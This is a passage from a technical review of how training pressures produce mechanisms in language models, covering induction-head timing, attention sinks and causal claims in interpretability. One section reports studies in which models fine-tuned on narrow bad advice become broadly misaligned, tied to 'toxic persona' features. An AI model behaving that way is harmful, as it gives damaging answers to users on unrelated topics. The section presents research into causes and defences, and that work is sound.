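Two of the predictions are wrong by more than a third, well outside the variation between seeds. The benefits of larger batches and longer contexts both seem to level off, which a power law can't reproduce. Raising the batch size from 16 to 128 cut the number of updates by a factor of 3.3, but raising it again to 512 cut it by a factor of only 1.2. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 saved 11% of the updates, while the law predicts 35%. The law's exponents therefore depend on which runs are included in the fit. Fitting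 these six settings alone gives a batch exponent of 0.47 instead of 0.37.

The learning rate may contribute to the levelling off. The researchers trained all of their own models with the same peak learning rate, then lowered the rate gradually over the billion tokens. Models with a batch size of 16 formed induction heads after about 5% of training, when the rate was still near its peak, while models with a batch size of 512 formed them after more than 40%, when it had fallen considerably. The law has no term for the learning rate, so it may not hold for a model trained with a different one.

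The exponents also depend on what one measures. When Aoyama and colleagues measured the timing of the rise in associative-recall accuracy instead, the batch exponent was 0.59 and the context exponent 0.80. For a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, that fit puts the rise at about 9,000 updates. If we use a forecast of when heads start attending to the right token to predict when the model starts giving the right answer, the prediction can be too early by a factor of three.

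### How much repetition is enough

The law predicts when induction heads form, provided that they form at all. To find out how much repetition they need, Aoyama and colleagues distinguished two properties of a text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Of those four, only the second A and the second E are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

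The researchers generated artificial text from the token-pair statistics of web text, forcing the second half of each sequence to meet a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 50 small models on different combinations of the two. A clear boundary separated the models that formed induction heads from those that didn't, and the heads did not form when either frequency or reliability was too low.

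Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 for every reliability tested above 0.1, but they never formed at a reliability of 0.1, however high the frequency. A text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many completed repetitions as one with the values swapped, yet only the first produced induction heads. This makes sense because copying would be right 90% of the time in the first text but only 10% of the time in the second.

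This boundary does not carry over directly to natural text. Induction heads formed in the web text used for the timing law, even though its average reliability is only about 0.07 at a context of 64 tokens, below the level at which every artificial dataset failed. One likely reason is that natural repetition is uneven. A surname may reliably follow a first name throughout an article, while the word after "the" varies, so a head can learn from the reliable cases even when the average is low. In the artificial text, all tokens had the same rate, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that is a sensible simulation of language.

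In a third experiment, they designed the token statistics, varying whether each token affects the next, whether tokens fall into categories whose members behave alike, and whether token frequencies follow a uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian distribution. In a Zipfian distribution, which is typical of language, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank.

No design produced induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 0.1, but every design with dependence between neighbouring tokens did when both were 0.9. The other properties mattered only near the boundary between these two outcomes. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when a design combined a Zipfian distribution, categories and dependence between neighbouring tokens.

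The first version of the paper concluded that dependence between neighbouring tokens is necessary for induction heads to form, but the revised version weakens this conclusion. Without this dependence, no heads formed as measured by prefix matching, but the scores for copying and recall rose strongly when repetition was high. Forcing tokens to repeat also creates dependence, which could explain the rise but not why prefix-matching scores stayed low. The researchers suggest that another copying mechanism may be involved.

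### Data that favour using the context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) had earlier linked repetition to in-context learning, but they studied which strategy a network learns, not when it learns it. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or look for the same character earlier in the sequence. They tested whether it used the context by giving it new characters with randomly assigned labels, which it could not have memorised. They tested whether it had memorised labels by giving it familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

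They varied the share of "bursty" sequences, in which the character to be labelled had already appeared three times. Raising this share increased in-context learning and reduced memorisation. In Aoyama and colleagues' terms, burstiness raises both frequency and reliability.

In-context learning needed many rare characters as well as repetition within sequences, and it kept improving as Chan and colleagues raised the number of characters from 100 to 12,800. It was also stronger when a character could have different labels in different sequences, and when the character appeared in different people's handwriting. All of these changes make memorising harder, so the results fit the race described by Nguyen and Reddy.

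No network kept both abilities when all characters were equally common, but a Zipfian distribution allowed the two to coexist. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the character at rank $x$ proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for natural languages, the networks memorised the ten most common characters and still used the context for new ones, but they never memorised the rare characters. The best value of $\alpha$ may differ under other training conditions, so the match with language could be a coincidence.

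The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters never learned to use context when trained on these data, under any of the settings the researchers tried.

### Why longer contexts can help or hurt

The timing law is a fitted curve that nobody has derived from the training equations. The closest derivation, in *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the law because it predicts that longer contexts delay formation.

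Sparse attention means attending to only a few tokens. In their task, a model sees $T$ random vectors with $d$ components each and must apply a fixed transformation to the last one. It has to learn both where to attend and what transformation to apply. In a simplified model they reduced training to two quantities. One is $w$, how far the model has learned the transformation. The other is $a$, how much the attention score of the right token exceeds the others. Near the start,

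$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1+a}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}}.$$

Each quantity speeds up the other's growth, like the two weights in the product equation, but here $w$ has to grow first. The plateau's duration is roughly proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$.

Zucchet and colleagues then studied two kinds of repetition. If the relevant vector appears $r$ times in the sequence, attention that starts out uniform gives it $r$ times as much weight, and the plateau shortens to about $T\sqrt{d}/r$. The other kind is repetition across the training set. If one particular vector takes the relevant position with probability $p$, the plateau is shorter by a factor of

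$$\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}.$$

With 64 components and $p = 0.5$, that factor is about 4. The model quickly learns what to do with the common vector and, in doing so, learns where to attend. It can then learn the rest of the transformation faster. This shortened the plateau even on test data without the common vector. But the advantage is temporary because the uneven data slow later learning, and more realistic models can overfit to the repeated examples.

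In a two-layer transformer, the same factors mattered but with different exponents. Plateau length grew as $T^{0.80}$ and shrank as $r^{-0.80}$. These exponents changed with the optimiser, the architecture and details of the task, so we can't use them to fill in the missing derivation of the language-model law.

The findings on context length may not actually conflict. Lengthening a natural passage increases both the number of repetitions and the number of tokens to search. If both doubled, $T/r$ would stay the same. A longer passage also puts more text into each update. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the benefits of more repetitions and more text per update eventually level off, while the search keeps getting harder. In a later set of runs with contexts up to 4,096 tokens, the emergence of induction heads was again delayed at the largest context sizes. They present this explanation as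 only plausible and warn that their law may not hold for large contexts.

The two groups also seem to disagree about repetition, which shortened the plateau in one group's experiments and left the starting point unchanged in the other's. This may be because they dated the change differently. Zucchet and colleagues timed how long the loss took to fall to a set fraction of its initial value, and this measure gives an earlier date when the change is steeper, even if it starts at the same time.

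### A test on three larger models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters through training. Pythia 1B was trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of texts, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE were trained on DCLM, a collection of filtered web pages. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. OLMo 1B and OLMoE were not used to fit the timing law, so they test it independently.

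Xu placed a pair of random tokens in a 256-token sequence, repeated the first token later, and measured each head's attention from the repeat to the pair's second token. A head counted as an induction head if this attention was at least 50 times a uniform baseline, or roughly a fifth of the head's attention. Xu dated formation to the first sampled checkpoint with at least three such heads.

The step numbers and token counts of the checkpoints imply about 2.1 million tokens per update for OLMo and 4.2 million for OLMoE. Both figures are consistent with a context of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, so the values below are ranges.

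| Model | Updates from the law | Tokens from the law | Xu's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 390 | 0.8 billion | about 6 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 330 to 390 | 0.7 to 0.8 billion | 23 billion |
| OLMoE | 250 to 300 | 1.1 to 1.3 billion | 20 billion |

At face value, the law's prediction is about 30 times too early for OLMo. For OLMoE, it predicts 1.2 billion tokens, more than 15 times earlier than the first published checkpoint at 20 billion. At least five heads already qualified by that checkpoint, so they could have formed at any earlier time, including when the law predicts.

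The Pythia results show how much the spacing of checkpoints can matter. Xu's main series has one checkpoint at 1.1 billion tokens and the next at 6.3 billion. The head that ended up strongest scored 3.9 at the first and 172 at the second, so the table dates the crossing to 6 billion. But in a separate check of the scoring method, Xu also examined a checkpoint at about 2.1 billion tokens, where one head already scored 125. For a single head, the true crossing came at least three times earlier than the table's date. A rise that begins near 0.8 billion tokens and passes the threshold by 2.1 billion would be consistent with the law, although Pythia 1B was one of the models used to fit it.

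OLMo is the only real test, and the evidence from it conflicts. By one of Xu's counts, one of the three heads in the final circuit already qualified at 2 billion tokens, the earliest published checkpoint, and a second did by 10 billion. Elsewhere, Xu says induction first appeared at about 10 billion. The 23-billion figure is also hard to reconcile with Xu's reports that the third head qualified only at the last checkpoint and that no head ever left OLMo's circuit. If both are true, three heads could not have qualified at 23 billion.

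The law could be right if the first head had formed by 2 billion tokens. If none had formed by then, the law's starting point of 0.7 to 0.8 billion tokens could be correct only if the rise were much slower than Pythia's. A slower rise is possible because repetition affects steepness and web text is less repetitive than the Pile. At a context of 1,024 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues measured a reliability of about 0.54 in the Pile and 0.14 in the web text they trained on, but they did not measure DCLM.

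Extrapolation explains much less of the gap. With a context of 2,048 tokens, OLMo would have exactly Pythia's batch and context sizes, so applying the law to it would require no extrapolation. OLMoE uses twice as much text per update as any model in the fit, but even if it still needed the same 390 updates as Pythia, formation would begin at about 1.6 billion tokens. A proper test would need OLMo checkpoints from before 2 billion tokens, or a new run at this scale with frequent early checkpoints and a prediction written down beforehand.

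### The function forms early, but the heads change

Xu's results on what happened after formation depend less on the missing checkpoints. Of all the heads that were either among the first to qualify or in the final circuit, only about a third were in both groups. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had almost entirely stopped showing the induction attention pattern by the end. The timing law tracks the strongest head at each checkpoint, even if that head changes, so it can forecast when induction appears without identifying which heads will perform it later.

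Xu switched off heads at the final checkpoint and measured accuracy on the induction test. In Pythia, removing the early induction heads that had faded made no difference. These heads now attended mostly to the first token of the text whatever its content, a pattern known as an attention sink. In OLMoE, one faded head attended instead to the earlier occurrence of the current token, and removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, a large loss given that accuracy was only about 4 to 5% at the end of training. A head can apparently lose the standard induction pattern and still contribute to induction, though the evidence comes from one model, trained once.

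Attention sinks did not appear together with induction heads in OLMo or OLMoE, although Olsson and colleagues had wondered whether several attention mechanisms do. In OLMo, the share of heads acting as sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after induction had appeared. In OLMoE, the share rose gradually.

Forecasting induction heads also differs from forecasting in-context learning in general. When a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, some heads, called function-vector heads, produce a vector that represents the task and leads later layers to perform it. Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge evidence from Yin and Steinhardt (2025) that these heads may be responsible for much of this few-shot learning. The timing law was fitted to copying heads, and there is no comparable formula for function-vector heads.

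## Tests in large language models

Researchers have also identified a training pressure and changed it in larger language models, some with 15 billion parameters. They have done this for attention sinks, where heads attend mostly to the first token, and for emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice starts to behave badly on unrelated topics.

### A head with nothing to read

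An attention head's attention weights must add up to one. Suppose a head compares its query with three positions and finds no match, so that every score is $-10$. Softmax gives each position a third of the attention, as it would if every score were $+10$. Only differences between scores matter, so low scores everywhere cannot switch the head off. It will still add an average of irrelevant content to the model's running vector.

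A sink gets around this. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, if the first token's score exceeds all the others by 10, it receives

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 999} \approx 0.96$$

of the attention. What the head copies from a token is that token's value vector. If the first token's value vector is a hundredth as long as the others, the head's output is at most about 5% as long as an ordinary value vector, so the head does almost nothing.

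Real models fit this description. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has a much shorter value vector than other tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to a preceding apostrophe if there is one, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. The marker had the shortest value vector, and the apostrophe had the longest.

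### Removing the sum-to-one rule

If attention sinks form because attention weights must add up to one, they should disappear when that constraint is removed. Gu and colleagues trained models with about 60 million parameters and different attention formulas. They counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average.

| Attention formula | Weights must sum to one | Sink heads | Validation loss |
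|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | no | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by its total | yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| ELU plus one | no | 0.8% | 3.69 |

The two sigmoid rows are the most informative. A sigmoid turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently, so every weight can be close to zero. Dividing by the total brought the sinks back, so the change from an exponential to a sigmoid was not what had removed them. Without the division, Gu and colleagues had to rescale the weights afterwards to count sinks. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to the undivided sigmoid cut the share of sink heads from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

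They also kept softmax but gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero, so that attention to this key added nothing to the head's output. About 73% of heads used the extra key as a sink, none used the first token, and the loss was essentially unchanged. They then lengthened the fixed value vector, so that unwanted attention to the extra key would change the output. At a length of 5, 44% of heads still used the extra key as a sink. At 20, fewer than 2% did, and 26% used the first token instead. When they added an extra value vector without a key, the sinks stayed on the first token. These results are hard to explain unless heads need somewhere to attend that has little effect on their output.

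Weight decay affects how many attention sinks form, but sinks don't require it. They formed in 15% of heads with no weight decay and in 41% with a decay of 0.5. They almost vanished at a decay of 5, where the model barely learned.

### Gates in a 15-billion-parameter model

A head can also switch itself off if something multiplies its output by a number near zero. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, added a gate of this kind:

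$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the output of the attention heads, $X$ is the current token's vector, $W_\theta$ is learned, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps each multiplier between 0 and 1. They trained mixture-of-experts models on 400 billion tokens. Each model has 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

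| Gate | Average multiplier | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate for every component of every head | 0.12 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One multiplier per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared between heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Cannot close below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The most important control is the gate in the last row, which adds the same parameters and the same kind of nonlinearity as the full gate but can't shut a head off. The sinks stayed with this gate, but perplexity still improved by nearly half as much as with the full gate, so much of the performance gain does not come from removing sinks. Extra size does not explain the gain either, because adding the same number of parameters as the full gate, 201 million, as more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.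 The full gate also removed the sinks from 1.7-billion-parameter dense models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

Qiu and colleagues set out to learn which gates improve performance, and they proposed the link to sinks after noticing that the best gates were mostly closed. The link is more than an explanation after the fact because the idea was already in print. They cite 2023 work by Bondarenko and colleagues, who found that gates reduce extreme concentrations of attention in smaller text and image models. The 15-billion-parameter result is best read as a test of this existing hypothesis at scale.

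*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces sinks to massive activations, a few extremely large values that early feedforward layers write into certain tokens. After normalisation these tokens look nearly alike, which gives heads a fixed target to match. This may well be how sinks usually form, but it isn't the only way. When Qiu and colleagues gated the value vectors instead of the heads' output, the largest activations fell from about 1,050 to 125, but the first token still received 30% of the attention.

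### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose a different benefit, which is that sinks limit mixing across the whole network. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes their vectors hard to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink does very little mixing. If every layer moved each token's vector halfway towards a common average, the differences between tokens would shrink to about a thousandth of their original size after ten layers. If each layer moved the vectors only 5% of the way, about 60% of the difference would remain. Real layers also add new information, so this example exaggerates the danger.

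Barbero and colleagues derived an upper limit on how strongly a change to one token can affect another. The limit grows with depth, the number of heads and context length, so they predicted more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts.

The results supported the prediction about context length. The test used models with about 120 million parameters, each trained on 5 billion tokens, and varied the context length while keeping the number of tokens per update fixed. Almost no attention sinks formed at a context of 128 tokens. Longer contexts produced more sinks, up to a plateau, and the models ended with similar losses. Gu and colleagues had already found that restricting each token's attention to a short window of earlier tokens also prevents sinks.

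The evidence that larger models have more sink heads is weaker. With a stricter threshold of 80% of a head's attention, 46% of heads were sink heads in LLaMA 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. But this compares only three models, which differ in depth, width and number of heads at once. Gu and colleagues examined five model families and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

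Barbero and colleagues also tested the benefit directly in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread. It spread much further when they removed the opening marker. Part of this increase may occur because a model trained with the marker always present stops working properly without it. In one of their own small models, removing the marker eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

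The two accounts are compatible, and the gating results can't distinguish between them, because a closed gate both lets a head do nothing and reduces mixing. The results do show that models can do without sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts, but Qiu and colleagues' gated models did slightly better than ungated ones at 32,000 tokens. A deep model may need some way to limit mixing, and sinks are the one available in ordinary softmax attention. A better test would vary depth while holding fixed how often heads have nothing to read.

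### A proof of necessity

Depth can't be the whole explanation, since even a single layer can need an attention sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved this for an artificial task. Each sequence starts with a marker with no content and has one trigger token at a random position. The model must output the average of the content so far at the trigger and zero everywhere else.

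If the model attended to ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero, it would have to erase their content. It can't, because the same weights determine what it copies at every position, and the output at the trigger depends on that content. The opening marker is the only token it can attend to without disturbing the zero output. Any one-layer softmax model with a small enough worst-case error must therefore put nearly all its attention on the marker at every position except the trigger. ReLU attention, which can give every token a weight of zero, solves the task perfectly with no sink.

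The behavior of trained networks matched the proof. One-layer softmax models put almost all their attention on the marker, while ReLU models put almost none there. For deeper networks, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position, and at least one head in a four-layer model had no sink.

This is the closest thing in the literature to a derived prediction that a mechanism must form. It depends on a task in which heads must sometimes output exactly zero, and language models have no such explicit requirement. It also applies to any network that solves the task, regardless of how it was trained, so it does not predict when the mechanism will form. In Gu and colleagues' 60-million-parameter models, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 updates, or about 1 to 2 billion tokens. In two of the billion-parameter models that Xu followed, they appeared long after induction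 heads, and neither account explains the delay.

In all three models Xu studied, the first two layers had no sink heads at any checkpoint, and sinks appeared first in the middle layers. Any theory of timing would have to explain this pattern. Xu calls the absence of sinks in the first layers an architectural property, but it can't be a property of transformers in general, because Ran-Milo's one-layer models form sinks and Gemma 7B's apostrophe head is in the first layer.

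Attention sinks are therefore an unusually clear case of meeting the standard for predicting whether a mechanism forms. Researchers had described the pressure toward sinks before the large experiments, the best controls changed little besides that pressure, and sinks disappeared, returned or moved as expected.

### Why bad advice generalises

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice or to be harmful in general, since both fit the training examples. Models often learn to be harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of prompts outside those subjects. The effect can appear even when fine-tuning changes very little. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites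 earlier work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues that produced it with a rank-1 adapter, which adds a single learned direction to one of the model's weight matrices.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) then investigated why models learn the general solution rather than the narrow one. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced the general solution. To get the narrow one, they trained on the same advice but added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other subjects. The penalty was the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The resulting model gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on other subjects, so a narrow solution exists and gradient descent can reach it.

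To compare the efficiency of the two solutions, they measured how low a learned change of a given norm brought the loss on the bad advice, which is close to Varma and colleagues' definition of a circuit's efficiency. To compare stability, they added noise to the learned change and measured how much the loss rose. The general solution reached a lower loss at the same norm, and its loss rose less when noise was added. It also had more effect on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that the model already used something like it.

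One plausible reason is that a narrow solution has to recognise a medical question as well as give a bad answer, while the general one can skip the recognition step. This is the reverse of the usual worry about memorising, since the simpler rule here is the harmful one.

However, this comparison is not a fully independent test of whether efficiency caused the outcome. Ordinary fine-tuning only had to lower the loss on the bad advice, while the narrow solution also had to satisfy a penalty. A solution found under an extra constraint will usually fit the original data less well, whichever solution training naturally favors. The stability result has a similar problem if unconstrained training tends to find robust solutions. The measurements are consistent with efficiency causing the outcome, but they would probably look much the same if something else had led training to the general solution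 first.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, without adding a penalty. They found no strong run that stayed better aligned on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. This supports the idea that narrow solutions are hard to reach, at least by changing the schedule.

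Several studies trace the preference to what models learn in pretraining. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies internal features that act like characters, including a "toxic persona", and finds that strengthening or weakening them raises or lowers misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused aligned models to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million pretraining documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This link is a correlation, and pretraining a model without such stories would test whether it is causal.

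*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026) comes closer to prediction by extracting the persona subspace, a set of directions, before any misaligned model exists. It compares interventions on these directions with interventions on random ones. If the model already represents a harmful character, fine-tuning only has to strengthen that representation. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which test questions would later get misaligned answers. Neither result predicts whether a new dataset will cause broad misalignment, but both use information available before fine-tuning.

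### Order, measurement and the verdict

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports, from more than a million model responses, that models mastered the narrow task first and became broadly misaligned late in training. This is the opposite of the order one might expect if the general solution is easier. It also means that stopping training early could avoid the misalignment.

This need not contradict the efficiency account, because the more efficient solution can take longer to learn, as in grokking. Models may also learn the general solution from the start, with a small amount of it being enough to change medical answers but not others. In that case, the change learned by the early checkpoints would already point in the direction of the general solution, but would be smaller. A researcher could test this by adding the early change to the original model at several times its learned size.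 If broad misalignment appeared, the general solution was already present.

The phenomenon's robustness is also in doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples, but that a difference in the length of the training answers explained most of the apparent recovery. With lengths matched, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, so the behaviour that an efficiency measurement is meant to explain can depend on the scoring, even if the measurement itself is precise.

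By the standard applied to attention sinks, the evidence that efficiency explains emergent misalignment is weaker on each count. Nobody derived emergent misalignment from efficiency beforehand. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the original result, and the efficiency explanation came later. The KL penalty changed which solution formed, but it penalised the general behaviour directly, which would work whatever made training favour that behaviour. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compared such a penalty with four other defences. Mixing in ordinary examples worked best overall when the examples were chosen by how differently aligned and misaligned models predicted them. This is useful for prevention, but it doesn't separate efficiency from other possible causes either.

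A closer equivalent of the sigmoid experiment would change the relative efficiency of the two solutions without changing the fine-tuning objective. Before fine-tuning, one could measure both efficiencies in several versions of a base model in which the general direction is stronger or weaker, and predict which versions will become broadly misaligned.

### Models whose checkpoints are private

Outsiders can at best study the finished weights of the largest models. Sinks still occur in LLaMA 3.1 405B, but its weights do not show when they formed. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, has weaker sinks than other models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which gives heads a learned sink of their own, real tokens no longer serve as sinks. Both results fit the predictions from the smaller experiments, although these recent open-weight models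 also differ from others in many ways besides their attention.

When a model's weights are private, nobody outside the developer can check it for attention sinks. The best available forecast depends on the model's design and training. A large model with ordinary softmax attention, trained on long contexts, very probably has sinks, and one with gates or a learned sink probably has fewer on its real tokens. Developers often don't publish which of these designs they use.

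Emergent misalignment is easier to observe from outside, because some companies let customers fine-tune models without seeing the weights. Customers can test whether bad data from a narrow domain makes a model misbehave elsewhere. They can't measure the norm of the learned change or add noise to it, so only the developers could find out whether the general solution is also the more efficient one in those models.

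## Showing that a training pressure caused a mechanism

Most claims about why a mechanism formed have weaker support than the claim about attention sinks but stronger support than the claim about emergent misalignment. Judging them requires understanding what a causal claim involves.

### The links in a causal account

On the interventionist view of causation, developed by the philosopher James Woodward, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y without affecting Y by any other route. A barometer's needle can predict rain but doesn't cause it, because moving the needle by hand doesn't bring rain.

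A training pressure affects behaviour through a chain with four links. For an induction head, the chain looks like this:

| Link | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data or objective | How much of the text repeats | Change it and retrain |
| Weight updates | The gradient on the head's weights | Compare repeated text with other text |
| Mechanism | The head's prefix-matching score | Score the checkpoints |
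| Behaviour | Loss on repeated tokens | Compare the model with and without the head |

Many experiments test only part of the chain from training pressure to mechanism to behaviour. If adding repeated text to the training data makes a model better at predicting repeats, an induction head may or may not be responsible. Disabling the head in a finished model tests only whether the head contributes to the behaviour.

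*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in studies of finished models. It uses Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Finding that a model's activations predict whether it will refuse a request establishes an association. Changing the activations and seeing more refusals is evidence from an intervention, but it holds only for the conditions tested and doesn't rule out other refusal mechanisms. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether a particular change would have stopped the model from complying with a particular prompt.

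The same levels apply to training. If a head's score and an ability rise together, that is an association, and retraining under a changed pressure is an intervention. Unlike biologists studying evolution, researchers can also rerun training with the same seed and data order and change one thing, which gets close to a counterfactual.

### Structures without a purpose

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned against assuming that natural selection had shaped every trait for its present use. Their best-known example was the spandrel, the tapering triangular space left between rounded arches when a dome rests on them. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the mosaics fit the spandrels so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around the mosaics.

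Naomi Saphra makes the corresponding argument about neural networks. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she criticises methods that examine only the final model and ignore how it developed. Her example is a bird raising a cuckoo's chick. Someone who knows how the behaviour evolved can see that the bird has been tricked, but for centuries Europeans thought it was being hospitable to an honoured guest. In Quanta Magazine, she adapts a remark by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky to say that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent."

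A structure can seem useful when it isn't for at least two reasons, which *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) describes in biological terms. The structure may be a spandrel, which is a side effect of learning something else. Or it may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, which means it was useful earlier but no longer is.

Disabling a vestigial structure can still hurt performance, because the rest of the network has adapted to it. Suppose an early component adds 3 to a token's logit and a later one learns to subtract 3. Removing only the early component leaves the logit 3 too low, though the network would do equally well if both were removed.

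Saphra accepts that gradient descent is not literally evolution. One difference is weight decay, without which vestigial structures should survive more easily.

### Class-selective neurons

Saphra suspects that the single-class neurons in image classifiers are vestigial. They were an early example of researchers assuming a mechanism's function. Because the neurons are easy to interpret and a classifier has to tell classes apart, researchers understandably thought that classification relied heavily on them.

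Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded selectivity, meaning how much a neuron's response differs between classes. Reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2% in one network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a standard set of small images. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10 images, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and removing almost all of it lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every model and dataset they tried.

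These results rule out the explanation that networks have selective neurons because accurate classification needs them, but they don't show why the neurons form. To investigate this, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, 2023) examined when they form. Selective neurons appeared in the first few epochs and then became much rarer without disappearing. Disabling single neurons showed that the network relied on the selective ones during this early phase. Penalising selectivity early seriously harmed training, while penalising it later made little difference to final accuracy. Ranadive therefore interprets the selective neurons in trained networks as remnants of early training.

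The network was also nearly linear in this phase, and Ranadive speculates that selective neurons are a quick, roughly linear solution to the task. It is still unclear how having these neurons early helps the network later.

Biderman and colleagues treat the later study as the explanation of the earlier one, but the two aren't fully consistent. If early selectivity is critical, penalizing it from the start of training should do harm, yet Leavitt and Morcos found that networks could lose more than half their selectivity without performing worse. A moderate penalty may leave enough selectivity for the early phase, or the discrepancy may come from differences between the networks. Testing both penalties on the same network would help settle this. In any case, whether selective neurons are useful depends on the stage of training.

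### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used the same method when training BERT, a transformer language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When the model is filling in "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". They call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by taking the word that each word attends to most as a prediction of the word it depends on, and checking these predictions against a grammatical analysis.

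In ordinary training, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the beginning of this period. Scores then began to climb on BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, so guessing gives 0.5. Observation alone could not show whether syntactic attention enables grammatical ability. The order of events suggests that it does, but the two showed no correlation across random seeds.

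They then changed the objective:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on hidden words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between word $i$ and a given word in $D(i)$. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

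| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
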